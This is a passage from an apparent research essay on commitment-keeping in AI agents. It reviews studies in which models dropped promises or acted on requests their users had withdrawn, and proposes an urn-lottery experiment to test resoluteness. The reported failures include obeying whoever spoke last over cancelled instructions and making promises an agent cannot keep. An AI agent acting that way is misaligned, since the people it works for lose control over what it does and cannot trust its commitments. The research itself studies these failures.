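The first column mostly reflects forgetting, the second resembles inertia, and the third combines forgetting with obedience to whoever spoke last. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them. Qwen3.5-9B would rate highly in a study that counted only kept promises, but it often acted on withdrawn requests. Wei and colleagues also had models keep a written record of their commitments. In four of the five models tested this way, the record stopped them from carrying out cancelled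 promises, which supports giving agents a record of the plan and its current status.

None of these experiments tests resoluteness, but a similar experiment with the urn could, by comparing choices after a white ball in five situations. In the table, the inertial agent repeats any plan it has stated, and the obedient agent follows the latest instruction. Both re-evaluate when they have no such plan or instruction. All the agents except the expected-utility maximiser use r(p) = p².

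| Situation | Policy-level goal | Step-wise objective | Inertia | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange pays a million; the agent has stated a plan | Million | Gamble | Million | Gamble |
| Orange pays nothing; the agent has stated a plan | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| Orange pays a million; nobody asked for a plan | Million | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| As in the first row, but the agent then learns that orange never carried a prize | Gamble | Gamble | Million | Gamble |
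| As in the first row, but a bystander says to gamble | Million | Gamble | Million | Gamble |

An expected-utility maximiser with fixed utilities for the amounts of money makes the same choice in every row. If it is cautious enough, it always takes the million, so it would look resolute if tested only on the first row. Only the policy-level agent switches between the two options in the pattern shown. An agent that is resolute only in that it keeps its commitments would differ from the policy-level agent in the third row, where it has no commitment to keep.

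The researchers should also offer a choice between the million and the gamble with no urn, to confirm that the model would then gamble. If it wouldn't, it would have no reason to break its plan. They should ask afterwards what the orange balls paid, to detect forgetting, and check that the model has the means to carry out either choice. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that make promises they lack the tools to keep, which would look like a broken plan here. The prompt shouldn't tell the model to stick to its plan, because the experiment would then test obedience. With 200 runs in each row, the margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points.

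A reasoning model like the one Tak and colleagues studied would probably gamble in every row, because it maximises expected value. To study resoluteness, researchers would first have to train a model to have a different attitude to risk. They could take two copies of a model that gambles about half the time and score both with r(p) = p². One copy's episodes would start before the draw, and the other's would start after a white ball is drawn. If the calculations for the urn carry over, the first copy should show the policy-level pattern on new trees and the second should gamble throughout. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, so it is also unknown whether either habit would extend to tasks unlike lotteries.
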